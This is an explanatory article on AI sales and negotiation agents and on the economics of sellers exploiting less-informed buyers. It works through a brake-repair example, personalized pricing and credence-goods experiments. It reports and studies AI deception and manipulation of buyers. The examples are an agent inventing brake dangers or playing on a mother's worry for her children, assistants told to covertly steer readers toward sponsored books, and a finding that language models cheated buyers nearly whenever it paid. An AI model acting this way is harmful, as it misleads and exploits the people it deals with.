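# AI Sales and Negotiation Agents and the Exploitation of Less-Informed Buyers

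## AI sales agents and what sellers can know about buyers

An AI sales agent is software that talks to buyers on a seller's behalf and tries to get them to buy. Online shops, hotels, language schools and repair firms run these agents on their websites, where they recommend products, answer objections and sometimes take the order. Most rely on a large language model, a program that has learned to carry on a conversation from vast amounts of text. A negotiation agent makes and answers price offers for one side of a deal. A buyer-side agent searches, compares, bargains or buys on the buyer's behalf. Economists have studied markets in which sellers know more than buyers for over half a century, mostly with human sellers in mind. AI could widen or narrow that gap in knowledge, depending on who uses it and for what.

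### A repair quote

Take an invented purchase. A driver hears a grinding noise when she brakes and leaves her car at a repair shop. A mechanic inspects it, and that evening the shop's chat agent sends her a quote of $480 for new front brake pads and discs. She asks whether the discs really need replacing. In the course of the conversation she mentions that money is tight this month and that she drives her children to school. After a few more messages she accepts. (The scene is not far from current practice: Graves (2026), in *Where AI Fits in the Modern Tire Dealership*, passes on industry experts' advice to tire dealers about using AI in customer service and sales.)

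The shop may know better than the driver what her car needs, because its mechanic measured the discs. It may also have a good idea of what she would pay, while she doesn't know the lowest price it would take. She knows her own budget, but a shop with records of thousands of earlier quotes might predict whether she would accept a $480 quote better than she could have that morning. The agent may also be able to predict what would persuade her, if it has learned which replies tend to come before a sale.

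These advantages can hurt her in different ways. A shop that exploits her ignorance of brakes can do too little work, do too much or bill for work it never did. One that exploits its guess about her budget may do the right repair but charge her more for it. One that knows how to persuade her may sell her a repair she would have turned down after a night's sleep. These harms also need different remedies. For example, a photograph of a worn disc would show her what the car needs but wouldn't stop the shop from charging her more.

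### How a sales agent works

The language model is only one part of a sales agent. *Selling in the Wild* (Tannenbaum, 2026) describes the other parts of Javo, an agent from Tannenbaum's own company. When a visitor types a message, the software looks up matching entries in the shop's catalog, stock, prices and policies, and passes them to the model. The model can also use small programs called tools to search the catalog, check availability, put an item in the cart, record a prospective customer's details or hand the conversation to a person. Instructions called the system prompt set the offers the agent may make, its tone and the rules for escalating a case. Before the visitor sees a reply, a filter checks its prices, discounts and policy statements against the shop's data.

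An AI sales agent gets its information about what a buyer needs from the catalog and any other data the seller connects. For a repair shop, that would include the mechanic's findings, which the driver has probably never seen.

An AI sales agent can learn what a buyer would pay from a connected customer database of past purchases, locations or browsing history, or from the conversation itself. None of the tools that Tannenbaum lists for Javo fetches a customer's profile, so an agent can evidently sell without one. In *Sell More, Play Less*, Su, Hu and colleagues (2026) built a test of selling skill in which language models try to sell consumer goods and financial products to a simulated customer. The model playing the seller is given product facts and selling points, but the customer's motives and worries are in a separate script, so the seller has to draw them out. Part of its score depends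 on learning the customer's budget, time horizon, tolerance for risk, competing options and authority to decide.

A seller who knows a buyer's budget and best competing offer can closely estimate the most the buyer would pay. But honest salespeople ask about these too, since it is pointless to show a $3,000 sofa to someone with $800. No one can tell from the questions alone whether the seller will use the answers to choose a product or to set a price.

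An AI sales agent can learn what persuades buyers through training. Tannenbaum started from an openly available model and trained it on 4.6 million commercial conversations, at first to produce the seller's next message. A second stage used 190,000 pairs of seller messages from comparable points in different conversations. In each pair, one message had come just before progress toward a sale, such as a booking or a stated wish to buy, and the other just before the customer stalled or left. This stage made the model more likely to produce messages like those that had preceded progress. Another 34,000 examples taught the model limits, including not to offer discounts outside the shop's policy or make claims absent from the catalog.

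This training seems to matter a good deal. Between May and September 2026, Tannenbaum randomly assigned 14.8 million visitors on 100 websites to Javo, to a general-purpose model with the same catalog, tools, instructions and filter, or to no agent. Most were assigned to Javo. Among visitors who used the chat, Javo's rate of purchases, bookings and sales leads was 21.6% higher than the general-purpose model's. Only the model differed between those two groups, so the gain must come from the model. Tannenbaum has a product to sell, which is a reason to want a replication, but the design is strong.

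The training rewards progress toward a sale, and the preference pairs don't record whether the customer needed the product. The limits rule out invented discounts and claims, but they allow an agent to recommend the more expensive of two suitable items if it describes that item accurately. Tannenbaum does report that returns, complaints and unsupported claims stayed within safety margins set in advance. That is reassuring for perfume and sofas, because buyers can tell when they are unhappy with them. But a driver who buys brake discs she didn't need has no way of finding out, so she won't return them.

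### Goods, prices and surplus

Economists sort goods by when a buyer can judge them. With a search good, such as a phone charger of a given wattage, the buyer can check what matters before paying. With an experience good, such as a mattress or a restaurant meal, she finds out by using it. With a credence good, such as many repairs and medical treatments, she cannot tell even afterwards whether it was what she needed. Phillip Nelson distinguished search goods from experience goods in 1970, and Michael Darby and Edi Karni added credence goods in 1973. A single purchase can mix all three. A driver buying new brake pads and discs can compare pad prices online and will notice if the grinding stops, but she will never know whether the discs needed replacing.

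A reservation price is the most a buyer would pay, or the least a seller would accept. Suppose the driver would pay up to $600 for the repair and the shop would accept as little as $350. Any price in between leaves both better off than no deal. Consumer surplus is the most buyers would have paid minus what they did pay, so at $480 the driver's surplus is $120 and the shop gains $130. If the buyer's reservation price is *r*, the seller's is *c* and the price is *p*, the buyer gains *r* − *p*, the seller gains *p* − *c*, and the total is *r* − *c* whatever the price. If the agent works out that the driver would pay $600 and quotes $590, her surplus falls to $10 and the shop's gain rises to $240. The total is still $250, the car gets the same repair, and nobody has lied.

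Measuring harm this way can mislead because a reservation price depends on what the buyer believes. Suppose the discs were fine and the driver, had she known, would have paid $200 for pads alone and nothing extra for discs. An agent that convinces her the discs are dangerous raises her reservation price to $600. If she then pays $480, she appears to gain a surplus of $120, but she has lost $280 relative to what she would have been willing to pay had she known the facts. Consumer surplus figures are therefore most reliable when the seller has not shaped the buyer's beliefs, a condition that is hard to meet in a sales conversation.

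Personalized pricing, which critics call surveillance pricing, means setting a person's price from data about that person. *AI agents are deciding who captures the value* (Manchon, 2026) describes a December 2025 test in which Consumer Reports and the advocacy group Groundwork Collaborative asked 437 volunteers to buy the same groceries through the delivery service Instacart. At one supermarket in Washington, D.C., a dozen eggs was listed at four prices between $3.99 and $4.79. Instacart said that it had assigned the prices at random and used no personal data. If so, this was a price experiment and not personalized pricing, even though people saw different prices. Such experiments still show a seller how much more its customers will pay.

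### Informing, persuading, manipulating, deceiving

An agent informs the driver when it reports that her brake pads measure 2 millimetres and that the carmaker recommends replacing them at 3. It persuades her when it argues for replacing the discs on the same visit because a second visit would mean paying for the same labor twice. The shop picked that argument because it favors a sale, but the argument is true and relevant to her decision, and she can weigh it.

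Manipulation is influence that works by deceiving buyers or bypassing their judgment. For example, an agent selling brake repairs might tell a driver that her discs will fail within the week when the mechanic expects them to last two years. An agent can also manipulate her without saying anything false. Suppose it has detected that she worries about her children, and it mentions driving them to school each time she asks about the price. These remarks give her no reason to think the price is fair. If they work, they do so by making her too anxious to keep asking.

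The border between persuasion and manipulation is disputed, and a real sales conversation can move back and forth between them within a minute. An agent can also be accurate about the product but deceptive about itself. Javo's greeting includes the line "I'm an AI shopping assistant", which is true but leaves the visitor to work out whom it assists. Most people will guess correctly on a shop's own website, but guessing is harder elsewhere. A seller ordinarily has no fiduciary duty to customers, meaning no legal duty to put their interests ahead of its own, but a buyer who mistakes a seller's agent for an adviser may listen to it as though it had one.

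### Who works for whom

Evidence about AI in sales comes from four settings, and a result from one may not hold in another.

In both Javo's field trial and the driver's chat, an AI seller dealt with a human buyer. The buyer can get tired, worry and reveal her budget, and the seller's agent can act on all three.

In some cases, the buyer uses an AI agent and the seller is human. Gribbins (2026), in *The Fleet Shop Gets an AI Assistant*, describes a tool from the software company Fleetio for businesses that run many vehicles. It reviews repair costs and approves routine work within limits that the business sets. The tool helps the buyer, who usually knows less than the mechanic, and a mechanic who pads a bill has to get it past a line-by-line review.

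If both sides use agents, the fleet's software and the repair shop's could agree on terms for a brake job without any person reading the messages. A remark about the school run would then frighten no one. The buyer would still have other weaknesses, because its agent has to work from some spending limit and may reveal it.

In the last setting, a sponsor pays the assistant that advises the buyer. *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) recreated this with 2,012 frequent e-book readers, who used either a search page or a chat assistant to choose a book to keep. The researchers had secretly marked a random fifth of the books as sponsored. In one version of the chat, the assistant showed sponsored books first and described them neutrally. In others, it was told to persuade readers to choose them, either with no label, with a "Sponsored" label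 and a warning, or while also told to hide what it was doing. Moving a buyer toward the option that pays the seller or sponsor more is called steering.

Buyer-side agents can end up in this last setting without anyone noticing. As Manchon points out, a shopper who sends an agent to a store gets back a short list, does not see the products it dropped and cannot tell whether the ranking reflects quality or payment. Meta offers its Muse agents free. *AI Is Supposed to be the Future of Shopping* (Landymore, 2026) reports that the company hopes to cover their cost with fees on the purchases they complete. Such an agent works for the buyer, but its maker earns no fee when the best advice is not to buy.

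### How much people use them

By the money involved, the sellers' own assistants seem to be well ahead of agents that buy for people. Wahba (2026), in *Black Friday will put AI shopping agents to the test*, cites an estimate by the consulting firm Kearney that Amazon's shopping assistant supported $12 billion of additional sales last year, about 2% of the company's business. Walmart reported that users of its assistant, Sparky, spent 35% more per order than the average customer. (People who were going to spend more anyway may also be the ones who open the assistant, so the 35% is not a measure of its effect.)

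Purchases by agents are much smaller. The payment company Stripe recorded $20 million in orders from AI agents between Black Friday and Cyber Monday 2026, Landymore reports. Stripe processed $40 billion over the same shopping days in 2025, so the agents' share was around 0.05 percent. Amazon's $12 billion, spread evenly over the year, would come to roughly $130 million for four ordinary days at a single retailer. The gap is wide, although the two figures measure different things and one is a consultant's estimate.

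Growth figures look more dramatic. Forter's *Agentic BFCM* (2026), a running count from the fraud-prevention company's network of merchants, put orders by agents during Cyber Week at 197 times the level of the 2025 peak season. It counts only orders that an agent completes itself, from finding the product to paying. This figure and Stripe's can both be right, because agents placed almost no such orders a year ago.

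Shoppers who ask a chatbot for advice, click a link and buy for themselves fall between these cases. Adobe's *U.S. Cyber Monday Hits Record $15.6 Billion Online* (2026) reports that visits to US retail sites from AI services rose 91% over the previous Cyber Monday. Those visits were 72% more likely than others to end in a purchase, compared with 17% more likely a year earlier. The chatbot did not necessarily cause the sale, since someone who arrives from one may have already compared products. AI assistants still account for under 1% of retailers' web traffic, according to an analysis by the consultancy Bain that Wahba cites.

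Surveys are harder to use because they disagree. Sataua's *Tech companies want AI to shop for you* (2026) reports a Bank of America survey in which 72% of Americans said they do not plan to use AI for holiday shopping. EMARKETER's *Cyber Week will show how well retailers have adopted AI* (2026) cites a survey by the firm Impact in which 69% of US consumers said they do plan to use it while shopping this season. Different wording may explain some of the gap. Shoppers who would use AI to find a deal or compare prices, the leading uses in Impact's survey, may still not want it to choose a present. Pew Research Center's *About a quarter of U.S. adults use chatbots daily* is a steadier guide to general use. It reports that 51% of US adults did not use chatbots at all in February 2026.

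Even fewer people would let an AI pay for them. *Visa survey finds trust gap in AI-powered payments* (Bacudo, 2026) describes a Visa survey of 2,065 US consumers, in which 72% had used an AI assistant but only 23% trusted generative AI to pay on their behalf. The survey also found that 61% would trust Visa to do so, though Visa has a commercial interest in handling these payments. Consumers' caution has some basis. Wahba reports that when Visa sent 22 personal AI agents to buy a television, a laptop and a hair appliance, only 57% of the shopping trips ended in a suitable purchase or suggestion.

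## The case that AI sellers will exploit buyers and the case that they will not

In 1999, two legal scholars set out the main step in the argument for being wary of AI sales agents, though they had cigarette makers and supermarkets in mind. Economists who put more trust in markets have disputed versions of the argument since. Both sides assume that sellers follow profit and accept that some buyers choose badly. They disagree about what competition does to those buyers, and about whether AI will mostly help the seller or the buyer.

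### Why tricks might survive competition

By the 1990s, psychologists had shown that people misjudge risks and prices in predictable ways. For example, 97% of consumers thought they were average or better at avoiding accidents with bicycles and power mowers. Legal scholars tended to treat such errors as fixed traits that a better warning label could allow for. In *Taking Behavioralism Seriously*, Hanson and Kysar (1999) objected that sellers also respond to these errors. If the wording of a warning changes how dangerous a mower seems, its maker will prefer the wording that makes it seem safest, because people pay more for a product they believe is safe. Advertising, packaging and prices can serve the same purpose. Hanson and Kysar called this use of consumers' errors market manipulation.

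Hanson and Kysar thought competition could teach manufacturers to exploit consumers' psychology, even though most manufacturers have never read a psychology paper. Firms try out packages and slogans, keep those that raise sales and copy what works for their rivals. A firm that refuses to copy a profitable trick loses ground, until "only firms that capitalize on consumer cognitive anomalies survive". Nobody has to intend this result. The article by Manchon and two co-authors describes something similar inside companies that use AI, where responsibility disappears along a chain of decisions that each look defensible. Two of the three call this "functional innocence".

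Hanson and Kysar called exploitation "inevitable", which is a stronger claim than their argument supports, because market selection favors whatever sells, including real improvements such as a quieter mower. They also conceded that it is difficult, if not impossible, to say in advance which bias will dominate in a given situation, so their theory predicts exploitation but not where it will occur. Their companion article gathers evidence from gas stations, supermarkets and above all the cigarette industry. Cigarettes are a strong example of marketing that harmed buyers, but an addictive product may be a poor guide to products such as brake pads or sofas.

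In *Phishing for Phools* (2015), the Nobel-winning economists Akerlof and Shiller brought a similar idea to a wider audience. They define phishing as getting people to do things that serve the phisher's interest and not their own. Some people fall for it because of emotion or bias, and others because someone has misled them. To explain why phishing persists, Akerlof and Shiller compare businesses looking for profits to shoppers at a supermarket checkout. Each shopper joins the shortest line, so a short line never stays short. Similarly, they argue, if exploiting a weakness in buyers would earn more than the usual profit, some business will eventually do it (quoted at length in Strether, 2015, *Angling for Dollars*). They call the outcome a phishing equilibrium. They estimate that car salespeople get about one buyer in three to pay some $2,000 more than the lowest price the salespeople would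 have accepted, an example repeated in a review from the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank.

An honest competitor can sometimes win customers by exposing a rival's trick, but the economists Xavier Gabaix and David Laibson showed in 2006 why doing so may be unprofitable. To illustrate with made-up numbers, suppose that fitting brake pads costs any repair shop $150. An honest shop has to charge at least that. A second shop talks half its customers into a useless $60 brake treatment that costs it $10 to apply. It makes $50 on each treatment, or $25 per customer on average, so it can advertise pads at $125 and still break even. Drivers who compare advertised prices go to the second shop.

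If the honest shop pays for advertisements explaining that the treatment is worthless, drivers who believe them will buy the $125 pads from the second shop and decline the treatment. The honest shop will have paid for the advertisements and still have no customers.

Competition does limit the damage in this example. Drivers who decline the treatment pay $125 and those who accept it pay $185, for an average of $155. That is only $5 more than the honest price, and the difference covers the average cost of the treatments per driver. Almost all the money from the trick goes back to buyers, but the drivers who were fooled pay for everyone else's discount. Heidhues and Kőszegi, in *Behavioral Industrial Organization*, start from a "safety-in-markets benchmark", where competition protects naive buyers by lowering the visible price, and then turn to the limits on that protection. The trick also wastes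 some resources. Competition Policy International's *Should Antitrust Survive Behavioral Economics?* (2019) points out that sellers who meet mistaken demand put their resources in the wrong place, as when a mechanic spends the afternoon on useless treatments instead of fixing brakes.

### What AI adds

Fifteen years after Hanson and Kysar wrote, academics had cited their idea often, but it had little influence on regulators. Calo (2014), in *Digital Market Manipulation*, suggested that one reason was that the harm was small. A price of $9.99 might get someone to pay a little extra or buy something on impulse, and it works on everyone in the same crude way. Calo expected that to change once people did most of their shopping through devices and websites that sellers design and that record what each person does.

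A seller with records of millions of transactions can find buyers' weaknesses without knowing any psychology. It can search the records for the moments when people paid more than usual, whereas laboratory researchers start with a hypothesis about how people go wrong and test it. If customers pay more for silver jewelry after a power outage, the seller can act on that without knowing why. It can then work out which weaknesses a particular person has, partly by asking friendly questions, and adjust its pitch. Calo describes experiments with "persuasion profiling", in which an advertisement tells someone who tends to follow the crowd that a toothpaste is a best seller, and tells someone who hates to miss out that supplies are limited.

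Good salespeople have always adjusted to each customer, and advertisers have long reached millions at once, but Calo claims that sellers had never before been able to do both. He calls the combination "the systemization of the personal". He doesn't object to all such tailoring. A website that enlarges its text for people with poor eyesight also responds to a personal weakness, and few people would object to that. He wants regulators to intervene only where the interests of seller and buyer clearly diverge, for example where a florist charges a customer more because it knows she has just fought with her spouse.

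Calo admitted that this was partly speculation. The early signs he cited included a patent application for advertising based on behavioral economics and a trade in "sucker lists" of vulnerable people. The method, at least, now exists. Javo learned from which messages had preceded progress toward a sale, without anyone having to explain why they worked. Calo had imagined a company first modeling what a rational buyer would do and then looking for departures from it, and he doubted that the first step was feasible. Training on sales skips that step. But a sales record doesn't show whether a message worked because it was a clearer explanation or a better trick, so the seller may not know which the model has learned.

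Language models also make tailored selling cheap. Strether notes that in a 2013 presentation Akerlof and Shiller defined phishing as the "sophisticated, professional behavior of large organizations", a phrase they left out of their book. In 2026, a repair shop with four employees can rent an agent that a specialist company has trained on millions of conversations. The mechanic who used to answer the phone might have felt bad about frightening a mother over her children's safety. Whether an AI agent would hold back depends on how its makers trained it and what the shop tells it to do.

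Consumer advocates who make this argument focus on prices. The Consumer Federation of America's *No Matter How Cute They Look, AI Agents Are Not Your Friends*, from October 2026, calls agents "a dream scenario for surveillance pricing" because they get more data, trust and access while bearing less responsibility. The point about trust seems right, at least in that people tell a helpful assistant things they would never type into a search box. The Center for American Progress, in *5 Ways the FTC Can Protect Americans From AI-Fueled Surveillance Pricing* (2026), says that AI is making the practice more intrusive, unfair and opaque, and wants the Federal Trade Commission, the main US consumer protection agency, to go beyond disclosure. Both organizations treat pricing based on personal data as a harm to buyers, but many economists don't accept that as a general rule.

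### The case for optimism

If sellers exploit every weakness they can find, it is hard to see why anyone has money left. Kling, in *Phools and Their Money*, puts this objection to Akerlof and Shiller in economists' terms. Their theory, he says, treats victims as people who buy at any price and exploiters as an endless supply. On those assumptions, everyone's bank account would be empty. Kling sees instead a world in which competition, social norms and regulation let mostly decent firms survive, and in which the great majority of transactions benefit both sides. He recalls the crude sales emails that filled inboxes in the 1990s, before spam filters became effective. (He does grant that most people choosing a mortgage are open to exploitation.)

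Kling's most useful criticism of Akerlof and Shiller is that they give no way to predict which markets will go bad. The distinction between search, experience and credence goods partly answers this. A restaurant that tricks people into a bad meal loses them as customers, but a shop that sells a driver brake discs she didn't need may get a grateful review, because she can't easily tell that they were unnecessary.

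Another objection comes from the economist Alex Tabarrok's review of Akerlof and Shiller's book. They rely on the idea that there are decisions no one could possibly want, and he replies that people disagree about which decisions those are. Akerlof and Shiller complain that supermarkets tempt shoppers into unplanned purchases, but Tabarrok is disappointed when he comes home with only what he planned to buy. He adds that not everyone is a fool, so protecting the foolish can hurt everyone else. He cites research by Adair Morse finding that payday loans, despite their terrible reputation, helped people avoid foreclosure after natural disasters. Sales agents would raise the same problem. A rule against suggesting extra car repairs would spare some drivers needless work, but it would also keep a driver from hearing that her brake discs are dangerously thin.

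Among skeptics of regulation, the Mercatus Center, a market-friendly research center at George Mason University, argues that policymakers probably have the same biases as the consumers they want to protect. The Cato Institute's reviewer thinks that buyers who have to look out for themselves become better negotiators. That is plausible for someone who buys supplies every week, but much less so for someone who buys a house once a decade. Practice also doesn't help buyers who never find out whether they chose well.

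AI offers a way around this last difficulty, because an agent can have the practice that its user lacks. *The Coasean Singularity?* (Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues, 2025) builds on the economist Ronald Coase's idea of transaction costs, the costs of using a market. These are mostly the time someone spends finding out prices, reading the terms, haggling and checking the work. Shahidi and colleagues expect AI agents to do these jobs for very little. An agent can read every review, ask many sellers for quotes at once and bargain for months. By drawing on millions of past transactions, it could give an ordinary home buyer "the negotiating power of a frequent transactor". For the driver with the $480 quote, it might find out within a minute what other shops charge and how thin a disc can safely get.

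They also expect agents to undermine the kind of selling that worried Hanson and Kysar. Many people choose phone contracts that don't fit their actual use, and phone companies profit from the mistake. An agent that knows its user's habits could pick the right contract. It would also be hard to sway with a countdown clock or a picture of a happy family. If enough buyers had such agents, companies would earn more by improving their products than by disguising their prices. The competitive selection that Hanson and Kysar feared would then favor honest sellers.

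Personalized pricing also has defenders. Calo quotes the economist Louis Phlips, who wrote in 1983 that an efficient use of resources generally requires charging people different prices. Suppose a repair costs a shop $350, and three drivers would pay up to $600, $550 and $400 for it. If the shop must charge everyone the same price, its best choice is $550, which sells two repairs for a total profit of $400. The third driver goes without the repair, even though she would have paid more than it costs the shop. If the shop can guess what each driver would pay and quotes each of them $10 less, it sells three repairs, at $590, $540 and $390.

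The third driver now gets her brakes fixed, and the total gain to the shop and the drivers rises from $450 to $500. Two of the three drivers are better off by $10 each, but the first loses $40, so the drivers' combined surplus falls from $50 to $30 while the shop's profit rises from $400 to $470. Whether this counts as a success depends on whether one cares more about access to repairs or about consumer surplus. Different numbers would change the balance, and a rival shop nearby would limit what the first driver pays, which is why field evidence such as Jean-Pierre Dubé and Sanjog Misra's pricing experiment matters. Shahidi and colleagues say that personalized pricing can make markets more efficient but may also lead to inequitable outcomes.

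### What each side takes for granted

The optimists' case depends heavily on buyers having agents that work for them. Shahidi and colleagues are open about this. They separate agents that people bring with them from "bowling-shoe" agents, which a store or platform lends to its customers as a bowling alley lends shoes. A borrowed agent is convenient and knows the store well, but it may steer people toward whatever suits the store. (One of the five researchers, Andrey Fradkin, is employed by Amazon, which has an interest in how people see such agents. The chapter states that the views are the researchers' own.)

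People who fear exploitation apply the same argument to the makers of shopping agents. A company that offers a free assistant and earns its money from seller fees is under the same pressure to exploit buyers as a manufacturer is. Calo raised this doubt in 2014 about legal scholar Eric Goldman's earlier proposal for software that would screen out unwanted marketing and let useful messages through. Calo wrote that it could work in theory, but that nobody was running such filters for the benefit of consumers. A buyer who can't judge a mechanic's advice also may not be able to judge her agent's advice about the mechanic. Such advice is itself a credence good, and the agent's maker can exploit that.

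The exploitation argument also has a weakness, which is that it tends to assume buyers have no AI agents of their own. The trick with the brake treatment works only while half the customers fall for it. If agents warned nearly all of them, the shop could no longer afford to sell pads below cost, and its $125 offer would disappear. An agent with access to repair records from thousands of cars might also detect that one shop replaces discs twice as often as its neighbors, which no single customer could discover. Reputation would then begin to protect buyers in markets where it has mostly failed to do so. But repair shops have little reason to share the necessary data, so this is only a possibility for now.

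Sellers can also respond to buyers' agents. Many economists expected the internet to eliminate price differences for the same product, since anyone could compare shops with a few clicks. Shahidi and colleagues acknowledge that this largely failed to happen, and that companies may respond to capable agents by hiding their prices in more elaborate ways. They also note that people are already writing web content designed to influence language models. An agent unaffected by a picture of a happy family might still be swayed by a product description written to exploit its weaknesses. Optimists cannot assume that AI agents are harder to fool than people without testing it.

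The underlying disagreement is about what a purchase proves. Tabarrok thinks that buying something is decent evidence that the buyer wants it, and that outsiders should be slow to say otherwise. Akerlof and Shiller think that people often buy what they only think they want. If they are right, the surplus calculations that favor personalized pricing are much less convincing, because those calculations treat what a person would pay for a product as its value to that person. Neither view can be right about every purchase. Tabarrok's seems safer for groceries, and Akerlof and Shiller's for a repair that the customer cannot judge.

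### The questions that divide them

No experiment can settle whose wants are genuine. But much of the dispute turns on facts that researchers can measure.

- **Do AI experts cheat?** If Hanson and Kysar are right about selection, an agent that knows what a buyer needs, and earns more by selling her something else, should learn to do so. Optimists would expect training, reputation or the rules of the market to stop it.
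- **Who gains from personal prices?** In the example of the three drivers, one more person got a repair while the drivers as a group lost money. Real markets could come out better or worse than that, depending on how well sellers can guess what people would pay and how many rivals they face.
- **How strong is steering, and can buyers see it?** People can resist a strong push if they notice it, and a weak one may not matter much. Calo's fears come true only if an agent can shift many choices without the buyers realizing.
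- **Do agents profit from private information when they bargain?** A negotiation agent that knows more about the product or the other side's limits could take most of the gains from a deal. It could also give its own secrets away. It matters too whether a buyer with a cheap agent loses out to a seller with an expensive one.
- **Which protections work?** Disclosure helps only if buyers understand what they read and can act on it. Legal duties and liability require someone to detect the wrongdoing, bans need a line between useful advice and manipulation, and a buyer-side agent has to be both competent and loyal.

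## Whether AI experts cheat buyers who cannot judge the service

Economists study dishonest experts with a market game in which the seller learns what the buyer needs and the buyer has to take the seller's word for it. Students playing the game cheated a lot, though less than pure self-interest would predict. In more recent experiments, language models cheated nearly every time it was profitable, unless their instructions told them to care about the buyer. These results support fears about AI sellers, but they come from abstract games and from two models that newer ones have since replaced.

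### The credence-goods game

Darby and Karni, who named credence goods in 1973, wanted to know how much fraud a market for expert services would produce. In 2006, Uwe Dulleck and Rudolf Kerschbamer reduced the theory to one model with three kinds of fraud. A mechanic undertreats a car if he fits new pads when the discs are cracked, so the driver pays and her brakes still don't work. He overtreats it if he replaces sound discs, and he overcharges her if he bills her for discs he never fitted. Undertreatment and overtreatment waste parts and labor, while overcharging only moves money from buyer to seller, at least until buyers become so wary that they put off repairs.

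*From Digital Distrust to Codified Honesty* (Erlei, 2025) uses a standard version of the game. Four sellers compete for four buyers. Each buyer has a problem that is equally likely to be big or small, and solving it is worth 10 points to her. Sellers can provide a big treatment, which costs them 6 points and solves either problem, or a small treatment, which costs them 2 points and solves only a small problem. They post a price for each treatment, in whole points. Each buyer then picks a seller or stays out of the market and keeps 1.6 points. A buyer who picks a seller has to accept whatever treatment the seller provides and whatever bill the seller charges.

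If every seller were honest, treatment would cost 4 points on average and produce 10, leaving each buyer-seller pair 6 points to share. How much of that gain they achieve depends on the rules.

Without rules, a seller who cares only about money gives everyone the small treatment and charges everyone the price of the big one, *B*. Half the buyers have a small problem and end up with 10 − *B*. The other half have a big problem and pay *B* for nothing. The average buyer therefore gets 5 − *B*, which beats staying out only if *B* is 3.4 or less. Competition pushes *B* down to 3, the lowest whole number that leaves the seller a profit. The buyer then earns 2 points on average and the seller earns 1. The other 3 points are lost because big problems go unsolved.

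Under verifiability, the buyer can see which treatment she received, so the seller must charge the price of that treatment. If *S* and *B* are the prices of the small and big treatments, the seller makes *S* − 2 on a small treatment and *B* − 6 on a big one. Buyers who know the costs can work out from the price list which treatment the seller would rather sell. The seller has no temptation to cheat only when the two markups are equal, which means *B* is 4 points above *S*. Competition brings these prices down to 3 and 7. The seller then makes 1 point either way, and the theory assumes that a seller who gains nothing by cheating will be honest. The buyer pays 5 on average, always has her problem solved and earns 5. A seller who profits more from the small treatment can offer buyers at most 2 points, and one who profits more from the big treatment can offer at most 3, so both lose their customers.

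Under liability, the seller must solve the problem but may still charge either price. He always charges the big price, *B*, so the buyer earns 10 − *B*. His costs average 4, so competition drives *B* to 5, and again the buyer earns 5 and the seller 1. Buyers with small problems pay for a treatment they didn't get, but everyone can foresee this, so *B* works as a flat fee.

In theory, then, either rule alone doubles the gains from trade, and buyers get all of the increase. The review *Credence goods in the literature* (Balafoutas and Kerschbamer, 2020) sets out the strong assumptions behind this result. For instance, buyers must all be alike and must commit to accepting the seller's recommendation. But a driver who receives a quote by chat can turn it down, and theorists have shown that verifiability may then fail to keep sellers honest.

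### How often people cheat

Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter (2011), in *The Economics of Credence Goods*, had 936 students play the game for real money over 16 rounds. They compared 16 versions, with and without liability, verifiability, competition and a chance for sellers to build a reputation. (Unlike in Erlei's version, a seller with no customers also kept 1.6 points.)

In the simplest version, each buyer met one randomly chosen seller and no rule applied. Theory predicted no trade, but buyers traded 45% of the time. Sellers undertreated 53% of the buyers with big problems. When a buyer needed the small treatment and got it, sellers charged her for the big one 88% of the time. Buyers averaged 1.0 point, less than they would have earned by staying out. Of 48 sellers, 13 gave the small treatment at the big price in every round, while about as many gave the right treatment every time.

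Liability worked about as well as the theory predicted, raising trade to 82%. Verifiability had almost no effect. Trade stayed at 50% and undertreatment at 60%, mainly because sellers posted equal markups only about 4% of the time. They most often charged 6 and 8, prices that split the gains evenly between an honest seller and the buyer but give the seller twice as much profit on a small treatment as on a big one. With no other rule in place, competition cut the average price paid from 7.1 to 5.4, but undertreatment rose to 73%.

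Students playing for pocket money may not behave like professionals, so researchers have also gone undercover. Balafoutas and Kerschbamer describe several of these experiments, some of them their own:

- **Taxis in Athens.** Researchers took 348 rides, posing as locals, as Greeks from out of town or as foreigners. Passengers who seemed not to know the city got detours about twice as long as those of the locals. Seeming not to know the fare system raised the risk of a bogus charge from 6% to 22%.
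- **Dentists in Switzerland.** A patient who needed no treatment visited 180 dentists, and 50 of them recommended some. They did so more often when he appeared to have a lower social status.
- **Life insurance in India.** Undercover customers asked agents for advice, and the agents recommended a suitable product as little as 5% of the time. Customers who seemed knowledgeable got better advice.

*Insurance coverage of customers induces dishonesty of sellers* (Kerschbamer, Neururer and Sutter, 2016) tested whether repair shops cheat more when an insurer will pay. Secret shoppers using identical scripts took computers with the same planted fault, a bad memory module, to 61 Austrian repair shops, according to Boing Boing's *Electronics repair shops overbill for labor when the customer has insurance* (2016). Half of the shoppers mentioned that they had insurance. The average bill was about €70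 without insurance and over 80% higher with it, mainly because shops replaced parts that worked and billed for hours they hadn't worked.

In these experiments, sellers cheated more when they thought the customer knew little or didn't care about the price. A taxi driver has to guess this from an accent, but an AI sales agent can use its written conversation with the buyer, who may have asked what a brake disc is. Pretending to know more may not help the buyer. In a later experiment with computer repairs, shoppers who offered a correct diagnosis paid the same as those who offered none, while those who offered a wrong one paid about twice as much. A buyer who repeats a chatbot's wrong diagnosis at a repair shop could therefore pay more than if she had offered none.

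### Why people cheat less than they could

Even so, 130 of the 180 dentists found nothing to treat, and many of the students passed up money they could easily have taken. Kerschbamer, Sutter and Dulleck (2016), in *How Social Preferences Shape Incentives in (Experimental) Markets for Credence Goods*, attribute such restraint to people caring about what others receive. They designed a version of the game in which a seller's choice of treatments shows what she cares about. Fewer than a quarter of sellers behaved as standard theory assumes, taking the most money for themselves and being kind only when it cost them nothing. A large majority acted as if they wanted either to avoid waste or to keep payoffs roughly equal, and a small group was spiteful.

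These motives also help to explain why verifiability fails. Equal markups remove the financial reason to cheat, but that is enough only if sellers have no other reason. When a seller has the equal-markup prices 4 and 8 and the buyer has a small problem, honest treatment leaves the buyer with 6 points and the seller with 2, while overtreatment leaves both with 2. A seller who resents earning less than the customer can therefore make their payoffs equal without losing any points. In the 2011 experiment, sellers with those prices overtreated 38% of such buyers.

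In other experiments that Balafoutas and Kerschbamer review, sellers who had made the buyer a promise cheated less, although nothing bound them to keep it. The review also reports that professional car mechanics supplied more needless work in a laboratory game than other participants did, possibly out of habits from their training. Human honesty varies with the person and the trade, but it supports markets in which no rule protects the buyer. A shop that replaces the mechanic at the counter with an AI agent may lose that support.

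### Claude 3.5 Sonnet as the expert

Erlei tested this with the October 2024 version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which is now more than two years old. He chose it because the other models he tried, including GPT-4o, had trouble following the rules of the game. Each market lasted one round, so sellers had no reputation to protect.

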